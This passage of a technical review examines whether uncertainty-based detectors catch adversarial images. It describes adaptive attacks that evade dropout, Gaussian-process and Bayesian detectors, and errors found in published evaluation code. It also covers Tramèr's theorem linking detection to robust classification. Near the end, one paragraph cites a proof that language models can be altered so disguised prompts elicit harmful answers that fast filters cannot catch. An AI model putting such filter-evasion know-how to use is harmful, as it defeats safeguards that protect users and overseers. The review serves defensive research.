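The dropout figures are harder to interpret. On unattacked images, Yumlembam and colleagues' threshold for total uncertainty rejected 74% of photographs and 85% of generated pictures, which would make the detector useless. But under every attack it accepted all the correctly labelled images. Either they used different thresholds in the two tests, or the attacks reduced total uncertainty for nearly every image, including those whose labels stayed correct.

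The attacks were also weaker than they could have been, since the classifier's accuracy rose with the perturbation budget. Between the smallest and largest budgets, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 40.6% under PGD and from 44.7% to 50.9% under FGSM. PGD at 0.05 made the classifier label every generated picture as a photograph, but it still labelled 81% of the real photographs correctly. The step size grew with the budget, so the attack may have kept overshooting.

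For a system that acts on accepted labels, the most important measure is the share of all images that are both mislabelled and accepted. With the Gaussian process at a budget of 0.01, this works out at 27% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD, although PGD caused more errors. An attacker would have done far better against this detector with FGSM, the cruder method. Neither method was designed to keep the variance low.

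## Attacks built to pass uncertainty detectors

An attacker who knows that a system rejects images with uncertain predictions will look for images that the model misclassifies with low uncertainty. FGSM and PGD are designed only to change the predicted label, so a detector that catches their images may still be easy to evade.

Sometimes a detector responds to a quirk of one attack algorithm rather than to anything that adversarial images have in common. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found this flaw in one of the ten detectors they examined. It used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a mixture of standard patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. The least variable patterns contributed far more to attacked MNIST digits than to ordinary ones. This happened because pixels in the margin of an MNIST image are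 almost always exactly 0, and the attack made them slightly positive. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the margin unchanged. On CIFAR-10 photographs, there was no detectable difference between attacked and ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner therefore tested detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- one who does not know that there is a detector
- one who knows everything about it, including its parameters
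- one who knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters

The early claims for uncertainty detectors relied on attackers who did not know about the detector.

### What the attacker has to achieve

Without a detector, the attacker needs a change δ within the budget that produces a wrong label. With one, the change must meet three conditions at once:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y,  U(x + δ) ≤ τ

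where ŷ is the predicted label, U is the model's uncertainty and τ is the threshold above which the system rejects the image.

A larger perturbation budget helps an attacker both cause an error and keep the classifier's uncertainty low. It adds changes that cause errors without removing any, so the lowest uncertainty among those errors can only fall or stay the same.

For each image, let d be the smallest change that causes an error, as before, and let d_τ be the smallest change that causes an error and passes the detector. Since d_τ can't be smaller than d, adding a detector moves the curve of successful attacks towards larger budgets, by an amount that depends on the detector and the image.

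In the linear example from the previous section, d is 4/255. With an entropy threshold of 0.3, d_τ is 6.3/255, where the wrong class reaches a probability of about 91%. The detector protects this image against attackers with budgets between 4/255 and 6.3/255, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can evade it.

An attacker does not have to use the whole perturbation budget, and so can make smaller changes when facing a detector that measures distance from the training data, which seems to penalize large ones. If the budget is large enough, the attacker can also replace the picture with a real photograph of another class, which any usable detector has to accept.

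The obvious way to search for such a change is to put both aims into one objective and maximise

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ U(x + δ)

where λ sets the weight on uncertainty. This can work badly when U is entropy, because entropy peaks at the decision boundary. Starting from a correctly labelled image, the quickest way to lower the uncertainty is usually to become more certain of the correct label, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

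It is easier to cross the decision boundary first and reduce the uncertainty afterwards. Feng and colleagues do this with an attack they call PGD+, which uses 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to lower the entropy, staying within ε of the original image throughout. They found that this worked better than using all 80 steps to cause an error or to optimize a weighted sum of the two aims.

### Dropout and Gaussian processes

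Feinman and colleagues' detector combined the variance of dropout predictions with a density estimate. Carlini and Wagner attacked the two parts separately. For the dropout part, they summed the variance of each class probability over 30 dropout predictions. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 on this sum caught 96% of the images made by FGSM and by an attack that changes a few pixels, and rejected fewer than 1% of unattacked digits.

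They then tried the stronger C&W attack. It picks a wrong class t and looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the score for class i and the distance is ℓ2. The first term keeps the change small. The second pushes class t ahead of every other class by a margin κ, and the constant c balances the two. When this attack ignored the detector, the detector still caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. That fits Feinman and colleagues' finding that dropout uncertainty is usually high for images that have only just crossed the boundary.

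Their first attempt to evade the detector largely failed. They treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, whose score exceeded the others whenever the uncertainty was above the threshold, and ran the C&W attack on the combined system. The detector still caught 60% of the images, so the defence would have seemed fairly successful if they had stopped there. No single value of c worked because the uncertainty is calculated from probabilities, which can change by orders of magnitude when the scores change only moderately.

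For the attack that worked, Carlini and Wagner sampled several versions of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up their attack losses, with no separate term for uncertainty. If every version confidently gives the same wrong label, the variance of their predictions is low. This attack fooled the network and passed the detector 98% of the time.

The C&W attack looks for the smallest change that works, so the 98% figure was not measured at a fixed budget. Evading the detector raised the average ℓ2 size of the change from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes were becoming visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still imperceptible but more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The attack also had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The experiment therefore shows that imperceptible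 changes can defeat dropout uncertainty, but not that the detector would have failed at the standard budget. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken.

The density estimate did worse on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked images had a higher density than their originals, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. Feinman and colleagues had found lower densities for most attacked images, so their result evidently depended on the attacks they used. On MNIST, the density estimate detected the C&W attack, but adding a penalty for low density to the attack let it evade detection, with an average change of 3.81.

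An attacker can also follow the gradient of a Gaussian process's variance, although Gaussian processes might seem safer because their variance depends on distance from the training data. With the variance formula given earlier, moving an image to within 0.83 length scales of a training image brings the variance below half its maximum.

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues attacked a Gaussian process classifier's accuracy and uncertainty together in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018). Feng and colleagues credit them with the first demonstration that Bayesian detection is vulnerable to attack. The 2018 attack is a good reason to discount Yumlembam and colleagues' finding that a Gaussian process rejected nearly every PGD error, since PGD was not designed to reduce the variance.

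### Faulty code behind the Bayesian results

The dropout result left open whether better Bayesian networks would perform better, and several later papers reported that they did. Feng and colleagues checked the published code behind these claims and found errors in all of it. The most common error was applying the softmax twice. The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and a Bayesian network's output has already gone through it because the network averages the probabilities from its sampled models. Standard attack software is written to take scores as input, so it applies the softmax again.

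Applying softmax twice makes every prediction look nearly undecided. With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class a probability of 1 becomes e/(e + 9), or 23%, for that class and 8.5% for each of the others. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, however right or wrong the network is, which gives the attack a much weaker signal to follow.

Bortolussi and colleagues' code had this fault and two others. It averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss for their average prediction. The networks also produced such large scores that many gradients came out as exactly zero. Feng and colleagues corrected the softmax and the averaging, divided the scores by 100 while searching for the attack, and then tested the attacked images on the original, unscaled network. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST, where the corrected tests used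 an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Network and attack | Originally reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Accuracy in the original figures was slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM, which was already a warning sign because PGD takes many steps and should do at least as much damage. Feng and colleagues do not dispute Bortolussi and colleagues' theorem about infinitely wide networks, but it evidently has little bearing on the networks people can actually train. The HMC networks' resistance to a gradient-free attack is also less impressive now, since that attack probably missed harmful changes that a working gradient attack can find.

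Smith and Gal's experiment on images of cats and dogs had different problems. Their code applied the softmax twice and left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so these layers adjusted each image using averages over its batch. The clean, noisy and attacked images were in separate batches, so the detector could have separated the groups by their batch averages.

The code also damaged the noisy images by clipping their pixel values to between 0 and 1, when the values ran from 0 to 255. This erased nearly all the content and made the images look alike. The network had very low model uncertainty about them and accepted them. Because the test counted noisy images as harmless, accepting them made the detector look better than it was.

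After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, neither total nor model uncertainty separated attacked images from clean ones better than chance, even under the original ten-step attack at 10/255. A stronger attack first made the network misclassify images with dropout off, then lowered the uncertainty over 40 steps with dropout on. It cut accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector. Smith and Gal's AUC scores of 0.66 to 0.73 for model uncertainty are therefore no longer good evidence that it detects iterated attacks.

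Feng and colleagues did not re-examine Gal and Smith's separate experiment with HMC on small digits, which is less clearly affected. That experiment computed gradients from a single draw of the weights, a weakness Feng and colleagues also found in the evaluation of another published defence. Correcting this and other errors in that evaluation lowered the defence's accuracy on MNIST under FGSM at 0.3 from 25.3% to 8.6%.

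To catch such mistakes, they advise researchers to check that the gradients don't vanish during an attack. If a randomised model still seems robust, researchers should attack a version with the randomness held fixed and see whether the same images fool the original.

### A test on half-attacked data

Feng and colleagues also trained new Bayesian networks and tested their uncertainty on sets of half clean and half attacked images. At every rejection rate from 0% to 99%, they rejected the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. The mean of these accuracies is the average selective accuracy.

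Suppose the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly. With nothing rejected, accuracy is 50%. Random rejection keeps accuracy at 50%, so the score is 50. A perfect detector rejects only attacked images until none are left, raising accuracy to 100%. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first, and accuracy falls to 0%. Feng and colleagues assume that accuracy changes linearly in both cases, which gives a maximum score of 87.5 and a minimum of 12.5.

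The exact limits are slightly narrower. When a perfect detector has rejected a share r of the images, with r below one half, accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r), a curve that lies below the straight line. Averaging the exact curves gives a mean accuracy of about 85% for the best detector and 15% for the worst.

The networks used dropout, standard variational inference, HMC or function-space variational inference. The last is a newer method that works with the functions a network computes instead of its individual weights. The detector used total uncertainty. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

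| Data and budget | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| | Variational | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| | Function-space | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| | Variational | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| | Function-space | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
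| | Variational | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| | Function-space | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

On CIFAR-10, every method scored about 20 against the iterative attacks, far below random rejection and close to the worst possible score. The networks were usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Ordinary PGD was enough to cause this. It did not use the uncertainty estimates, but it pushed the images deep into the wrong class.

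Uncertainty helped against FGSM, but the scores of 77 to 85 are due in large part to the weakness of the attack. FGSM left the CIFAR-10 networks correct on 26–44% of the attacked images, so even random rejection would have scored between 60 and 69.

The detector still beat random rejection under an iterative attack in only one case, HMC on MNIST. Its score of about 60 suggests that a better approximation to the posterior can preserve some useful uncertainty, even when the network mislabels more than 99% of the attacked digits. But 60 is closer to random rejection than to the best possible score, so the result does not show that the detector would be good enough to use. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC fell below random even though the budget was only a third as large. PGD+ is a general method that was not tuned for HMC, so a more specialised attack might lower the MNIST score.

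The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and whether a large one would keep more of its uncertainty under attack is still unknown.

Feng and colleagues then attacked only the uncertainty estimates, using images that belonged to none of the network's classes. They gave CIFAR-10 networks a mixture of ordinary test images and photographs of house numbers, and altered the photographs to make the networks more certain about them. The three methods scored between 78 and 81 without the attack. With PGD they all scored about 15, the minimum possible, so the networks rejected nearly all the genuine CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers. Uncertainty-based detection assumes that models are uncertain about images unlike their training data, but here an attacker could remove that uncertainty with a perturbation of at most 8/255.

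#### Smaller budgets

These tests used only one budget for each dataset. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues measure robust accuracy at smaller budgets and find no marked advantage for Bayesian networks over ordinary ones. Accuracy at these smaller budgets varied a good deal with the random seed and training settings, while at the largest budget every setting failed. A Bayesian network may therefore look more robust at a small budget because of a lucky choice of settings.

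They did not measure detection at the smaller budgets and leave this for future work. This gap matters because uncertainty should be hardest to suppress when the attacker can barely reach the decision boundary. A detector that is useless at 8/255 could still have some value at 1/255 or 2/255, but these experiments don't measure how much.

### Can a defender avoid these attacks?

These attacks can work even without the detector's parameters, which real attackers may seldom have. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different parts of the data, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. Against dropout uncertainty on MNIST, 90% of the attacks worked. Making the changes to the images 15% larger raised this to 98%. The density estimate also failed against an attacker who had only 5% of the training data and used it to build a separate estimate.

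These attackers knew what kind of detector they faced and had suitable training data. Someone with less information would probably do worse, and Feng and colleagues did not test attacks from separate models on their Bayesian networks. But keeping the parameters secret isn't enough to stop these attacks.

Secret randomness is more promising. If the system chooses new dropout units for every prediction, even an attacker with full access can't know which units will be active. The attacker can still look for a change that works for most choices, as Carlini and Wagner did, and such a change also tends to work on networks the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, the randomness made the necessary change five times as large. But at 8/255, Feng and colleagues' attack needed only ten random draws per step to bring the dropout detector's score down to 20.

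The evidence that better inference improves robustness is weaker, apart from the HMC result on MNIST. Feng and colleagues conclude that function-space variational inference was more robust than the two older methods on their larger networks, but on CIFAR-10 the three methods' scores under PGD+ differ by less than half a point, which is too little to matter. On MNIST, function-space inference scored lowest.

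Combining several signals makes an attack harder in principle, because the image must pass every detector at once. The smallest change that passes two detectors is at least as large as the smallest change that passes either alone, but it may be hardly any larger if the same change lowers both signals. Carlini and Wagner didn't attack Feinman and colleagues' two signals together, so their results don't show how much harder the combination would have made the attack. A system that rejects an image when either detector flags it will also reject more ordinary images, unless the defender loosens the thresholds.

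### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors use more information than the variance of a few predictions, but some are still tested only against attacks that don't target the detector.

#### Detectors for single images

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine three kinds of signal. One network sorts each image into six types: clean, FGSM, PGD and three attacks that use patches, rotations or changes to an object's appearance. The system then makes ten altered copies of the image, with flips, blur and compression, and measures how much the classifier's labels and internal features vary. A final network turns these measurements into amounts of evidence for each type. If eᵢ is the evidence for type i, the uncertainty is

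u = 6 / Σ (eᵢ + 1)

This is 1 when there is no evidence at all and 0.1 when the evidence adds up to 54.

On a reduced version of ImageNet, AEGIS had an AUC of 0.96 against FGSM and 0.94 against PGD. Against AutoAttack, C&W and DeepFool, which were not used in training, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.86. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 when the attacked images came from a different network.

Boughdiri and colleagues report no attack aimed at the detector and give no perturbation budgets, so their results are comparable to the 96% detection of simple attacks in 2017, before anyone targeted dropout. An attacker could look for a change that makes all ten copies receive the same wrong label with high confidence, much as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout. Boughdiri and colleagues also say they trained the final network on clean images only, so it is unclear how it learned to tell five kinds of attack apart.

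In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attack their own detector. They keep the original classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. If the classifier labels an image as a cat, the detector's score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for "cat". The system rejects the image when the score exceeds a threshold that would reject about 5% of clean images.

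To train the verifier, they generate images within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 that meet three aims:

- the classifier gives a chosen wrong label
- the verifier loses confidence in the correct label
- the classifier's internal activity resembles its typical activity for the chosen class, which they call the class's signature

The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels. The signatures are not used after training. The table shows the bypass rate when the attacker targets both the classifier and the verifier. The bypass rate is the share of images that fool the classifier and pass the verifier.

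| Attack | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| AutoAttack followed by PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| C&W, ℓ2 budget 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The verifier rejects over 40% of successful ℓ∞ attacks even when the attacker has full knowledge of it, and this result changes little with the search method. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the verifier performs substantially better than older confidence and feature detectors under direct attack. But more than half of the attacks still go undetected. Lowering the false rejection rate to 1% cuts detection on CIFAR-10 to 22%.

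The C&W results are partly due to a larger perturbation budget. The ℓ2 budget of 3.0 is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and well above 1.74, the largest ℓ2 norm possible under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. STL-10 images are normally 96×96, with nine times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, so the same ℓ2 budget is relatively smaller for them. This may explain why the attack did much worse on STL-10.

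Much of the verifier's strength comes from ordinary adversarial training, which teaches it to label attacked images correctly. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is 86%, compared with 93% for the original classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that training on detector-aware attacks accounted for most of the improvement, while the signatures mainly helped accuracy on clean images. The results therefore support robust training more than they support using uncertainty to detect attacks.

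GraphRectify represents a network's intermediate features as graphs so that a detector built for one architecture can work with another. This could save a defender from building a new detector for every classifier. It doesn't by itself make the detector harder to evade, so each transferred detector would still need to be tested against attacks designed to evade it.

#### Detectors for batches

A batch detector asks whether a group of images differs from ordinary ones, without deciding which images are to blame. Carlini and Wagner tested an early version and found that it missed the C&W attack even when it compared 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at once. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, get far better results by looking at features inside the classifier. They measure two things:

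- how widely the features of the batch are spread, compared with those of clean reference images
- how each image's features vary when small random noise is added 200 times

USAD combines both measures into one statistic. To set the threshold, it pools the reference and query images, divides them at random 100 times, and recomputes the statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed values. This limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches, but only if the reference images are representative. On a newer collection of CIFAR-10 photographs, the two measures used separately raised false alarms for 8% and 10% of clean batches.

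The table shows how often USAD detected a batch of 50 attacked images when the attacker ignored it.

| Budget | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66% | 22% | 14% |
| 2/255 | 93% | 81% | 31% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger changes are easier to detect with USAD, unlike with total entropy on single images, because USAD can raise an alarm when a batch's features are either unusually tightly packed or unusually spread out.

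Zhou and colleagues then let the attacker include the detector's statistic in the attack objective, using a perturbation size of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. They tested USAD and each of its two component measures against an attack aimed at that specific measure.

| Images in the batch | Spread alone | Response to noise alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 39% | 82% |
| 30 | 42% | 77% | 100% |
| 50 | 61% | 91% | 100% |

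The attack cut the detection rate of the spread measure from 100% to 19% for batches of ten, but the combined detector still caught 82%. This is the best evidence so far that combining signals can help. It may also mean that the attack was poor at optimizing a more complicated objective. Zhou and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for five steps, compared with 80 for PGD+ and for the attacks on the verifier.

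A longer attack evaded detection much more often. Zhou and colleagues ran a detector-aware version of C&W for 200 steps per image, and USAD detected only 45% of batches of 50. The noise measure alone detected 42%, so combining the signals helped little this time. The changes were tiny, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.07, which must account for some of the drop, but an attacker can choose tiny changes if they work. PFD, a single-image detector from 2025, detected none of the images when the same kind of attack targeted it.

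An attacker can also evade a batch detector by mixing a few attacked images with many ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with PGD images at 8/255 and a reference set of 100 clean images. When 10% of the images in a batch were attacked, USAD detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. At 5%, detection dropped to 15% and 40%. At 2%, it was 5% and 11%, hardly above the false alarm rate.

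If an attacker halves the share of attacked images, the defender needs roughly four times the effective sample size to keep the same chance of missing the attack. The effective sample size is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m queries. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 queries to 1,000 raises the effective size only from 33 to 91, so the defender needs more reference images too. These tests used ordinary PGD, and an attacker could combine dilution with an attack on the statistic.

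## Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Attackers have beaten uncertainty detectors one at a time, but a new one might still work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. Anyone with a detector that works at a perturbation budget of ε can turn it into a classifier that resists attacks at ε/2 and never rejects an image. If computing time is unlimited, detection is therefore easier than classification by at most a factor of two in the budget.

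### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr considers a classifier that may reject an image instead of labelling it. It is robust on a test image x, whose correct label is y, if:

- it accepts x itself and labels it y
- it either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of x

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images that meet both conditions. The condition on x stops a detector from scoring well by rejecting every input.

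The new classifier handles a possibly attacked image z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, output its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose that the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and that an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The new classifier then always outputs y:

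1. The search cannot come back empty, because x lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x.
2. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first. But x′ is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x.
3. The detector correctly labels every image that it accepts within ε of x. The output is therefore y, whether it comes from z, x or x′.

The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is thus at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the four usual norms. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it changes, violates the triangle inequality.

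Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

False rejections carry over as possible errors. If the detector rejects x, the search may find nothing, or only an accepted image with the wrong label. Tramèr therefore counts a rejected clean image as a failure, and adds up the three ways in which a detector can fail:

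robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (error rate on clean images + false rejection rate + share of attacks missed)

For a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, so its robust accuracy with detection was at least 56%. The true figure may be higher, because the sum counts some images twice. On clean images, the new classifier is at least as accurate as the detector, since it keeps every accepted label and may also classify some rejected images correctly.

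Proofs that limit all classifiers, however slow, therefore limit detectors too. If no classifier can reach a certain robust accuracy at ε, no detector can reach it at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's budget as ε/2 in one such example, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

#### The reverse construction

A classifier that is robust at ε/2 also yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε to an image w, and the detector accepts w with a wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of w must then have that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and w. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint to exist. Under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, the average of the two images is a midpoint.

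The factor of two can make a large difference. The small CIFAR-10 network from *Towards One-for-All Robustness*, for example, was 66.7% accurate at 4/255 but only 43.5% at 8/255. If we take those figures at face value, the detector built from it would have 66.7% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, a gain of 23 points. But it would accept and correctly label only 66.7% of clean images, down from 92.1%, because it would reject every image too close to a decision boundary.

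### An infeasible construction as a check on claims

The search that turns a detector into a classifier is too large to carry out. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can usually take nine levels, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. A gradient-based search is much faster, but it may miss the images the detector accepts, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

The construction is still informative because it needs no extra training data. It takes a finished detector and does all its extra computation at prediction time. If a claim about a detector is true, then a robust classifier trained on the same data must also exist, and it differs from existing classifiers only in its enormous running time.

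Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust through extra running time alone, and that training data seem to be the scarcer resource. Earlier researchers had proved, for one artificial task, that a more robust classifier needs more data however much computing power it has. Adversarial training also reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new ones. This is a plausibility argument, and a clever use of computation at prediction time could overturn it. However, a 2022 evaluation of defences that use extra computation on each input found that none improved on fixed models.

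Suppose a new detector has 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The theorem implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 can be built from it. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at 4/255, so the detector would have implied a breakthrough in classification. RobustBench's current leader has 73.7% even at 8/255, so its accuracy at 4/255 is probably in the eighties. A claim of 80% for a detector would therefore no longer be remarkable, though 90% still would be.

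A detector can also pass this check. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier missed 57% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an error rate of 7% and a false rejection rate of about 5%. Its robust accuracy with detection is therefore between 31% and 43%. A classifier with that accuracy at 4/255 would not be surprising.

### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021. The table compares the best classifiers of the time with eight of these detectors, one by Hendrycks and Gimpel and the others by Feinman, Raghuram, Miller, Lee, Li, Yu and Roth, each with colleagues. The detector figures are lower bounds.

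| Detector | Data and budget ε | With detection, at ε | Best classifier, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Li | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Yu | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
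| Roth | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr describes all twelve as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for nine of them, which led by more than ten percentage points, but the other three led by 2, 4 and 7 points.

Most of the detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of worst-case performance. Researchers who reported catching a few known attacks did not necessarily mean to claim more. But anyone who reads their results as measures of robustness is accepting a breakthrough that the researchers never mentioned.

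Stronger attacks broke many of these detectors. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded the one by Feinman and colleagues. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attacked the one by Li and colleagues, which scores each class with three networks over ten random draws and rejects images with unusual class probabilities. The detector's complexity made it hard to evaluate, and the attack succeeded by concentrating on its most important parts. Researchers could have used the theorem to flag the claims before anyone designed an attack. A detector that passes this check may still fail, because an unremarkable claim can also be false.

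#### Detectors with proofs

Some defences come with a proof for each image, so a weak attack can't inflate their accuracy figures. These figures fit the factor of two closely. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified CIFAR-10 classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. The match is suggestive, although unlimited computation would help certified defences in particular, since any classifier could then be certified by checking every image in the neighbourhood.

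In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) propose a detector with a new kind of guarantee. It rounds each pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, depending on a secret bit. It then compares the image's neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours in a network's feature space, on the theory that an attack disturbs the two differently. They say earlier detectors had no theoretical guarantees, but this overlooks the certified detector in Tramèr's comparison. They treat certified classification as a separate problem.

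Tramèr's theorem implies that a detector guaranteed to catch every harmful change up to 8/255 could be used to build a classifier guaranteed to resist such changes up to 4/255. Kaul and colleagues' proofs don't provide this detection guarantee. They rely on assumptions about how the network responds to changes, and they cover only an image's nearest neighbours, while three of the detector's six measurements compare the image with distant reference points.

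### Attackers with limited computation

Tramèr's definition counts every harmful image within the budget, even one that no attacker could ever find. A detector might fail by this standard and still be safe in practice. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, construct such a case from digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check:

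1. Attach to each image a signature and the public key needed to check it.
2. Encode the public key so redundantly that a small change to the input can't replace it with another.
3. Reject any input whose signature doesn't match its image.

An attacker who alters the image needs a new signature, and forging one is computationally infeasible. But valid forgeries exist within the budget, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every possibility.

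This shows that limits on the attacker can matter a great deal, but ordinary photographs don't have signatures. Garg and colleagues also show that the benefit extends beyond detection. They construct a two-class task and a classifier that never rejects an input. Feasible attacks on this classifier almost never succeed, but an unlimited attacker can reduce it to guessing.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that, for classification, detecting attacks is equivalent to answering correctly despite them when the attacker and defender both have limited computation. A later version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), shows how to turn a defence that corrects its answers at prediction time into one that detects attacks. The defender publishes a fixed model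 and secretly flips a coin to decide whether to flag the inputs that the original defence would flag or those on which the corrected label differs from the model's. Each image has only one correct label, so if they differ, at least one of the two labels is wrong.

This conversion needs no infeasible search and has no factor of two, because the attacker may submit any input. But the guarantee is much weaker. It concerns how often the system flags attacked inputs compared with natural ones, and any noticeable difference counts as a success. In one of Gluch and colleagues' numerical examples, a defence succeeds if the attacker causes errors on no more than 54% of inputs, or if the flag rate shifts by at least a tenth of a percentage point. An operator could not use this guarantee to decide which images to reject.

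A detector may also use too little computation to recognize attacks. For language models, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that one can modify a model so that disguised prompts provoke harmful answers, while no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from ordinary ones. The proof relies on specially constructed models and does not apply directly to images, but it is a reason not to expect a detector that uses very little computation to protect a classifier that uses much more.

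### Rejecting images after seeing the whole batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the perturbation budget and lets the attacker replace test images with anything. Its learner receives the whole batch of unlabelled test images before choosing which to reject. If it couldn't reject any, it would have to label pictures unlike anything in its training data. It also needs the batch, because otherwise an attacker who finds one ordinary-looking image that the classifier gets wrong could submit it over and over.

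Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with a fixed class of two-label classifiers, one of which labels everything correctly:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training images.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training image, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted test images.
3. If they disagree on more than a share r of the batch, reject every image on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

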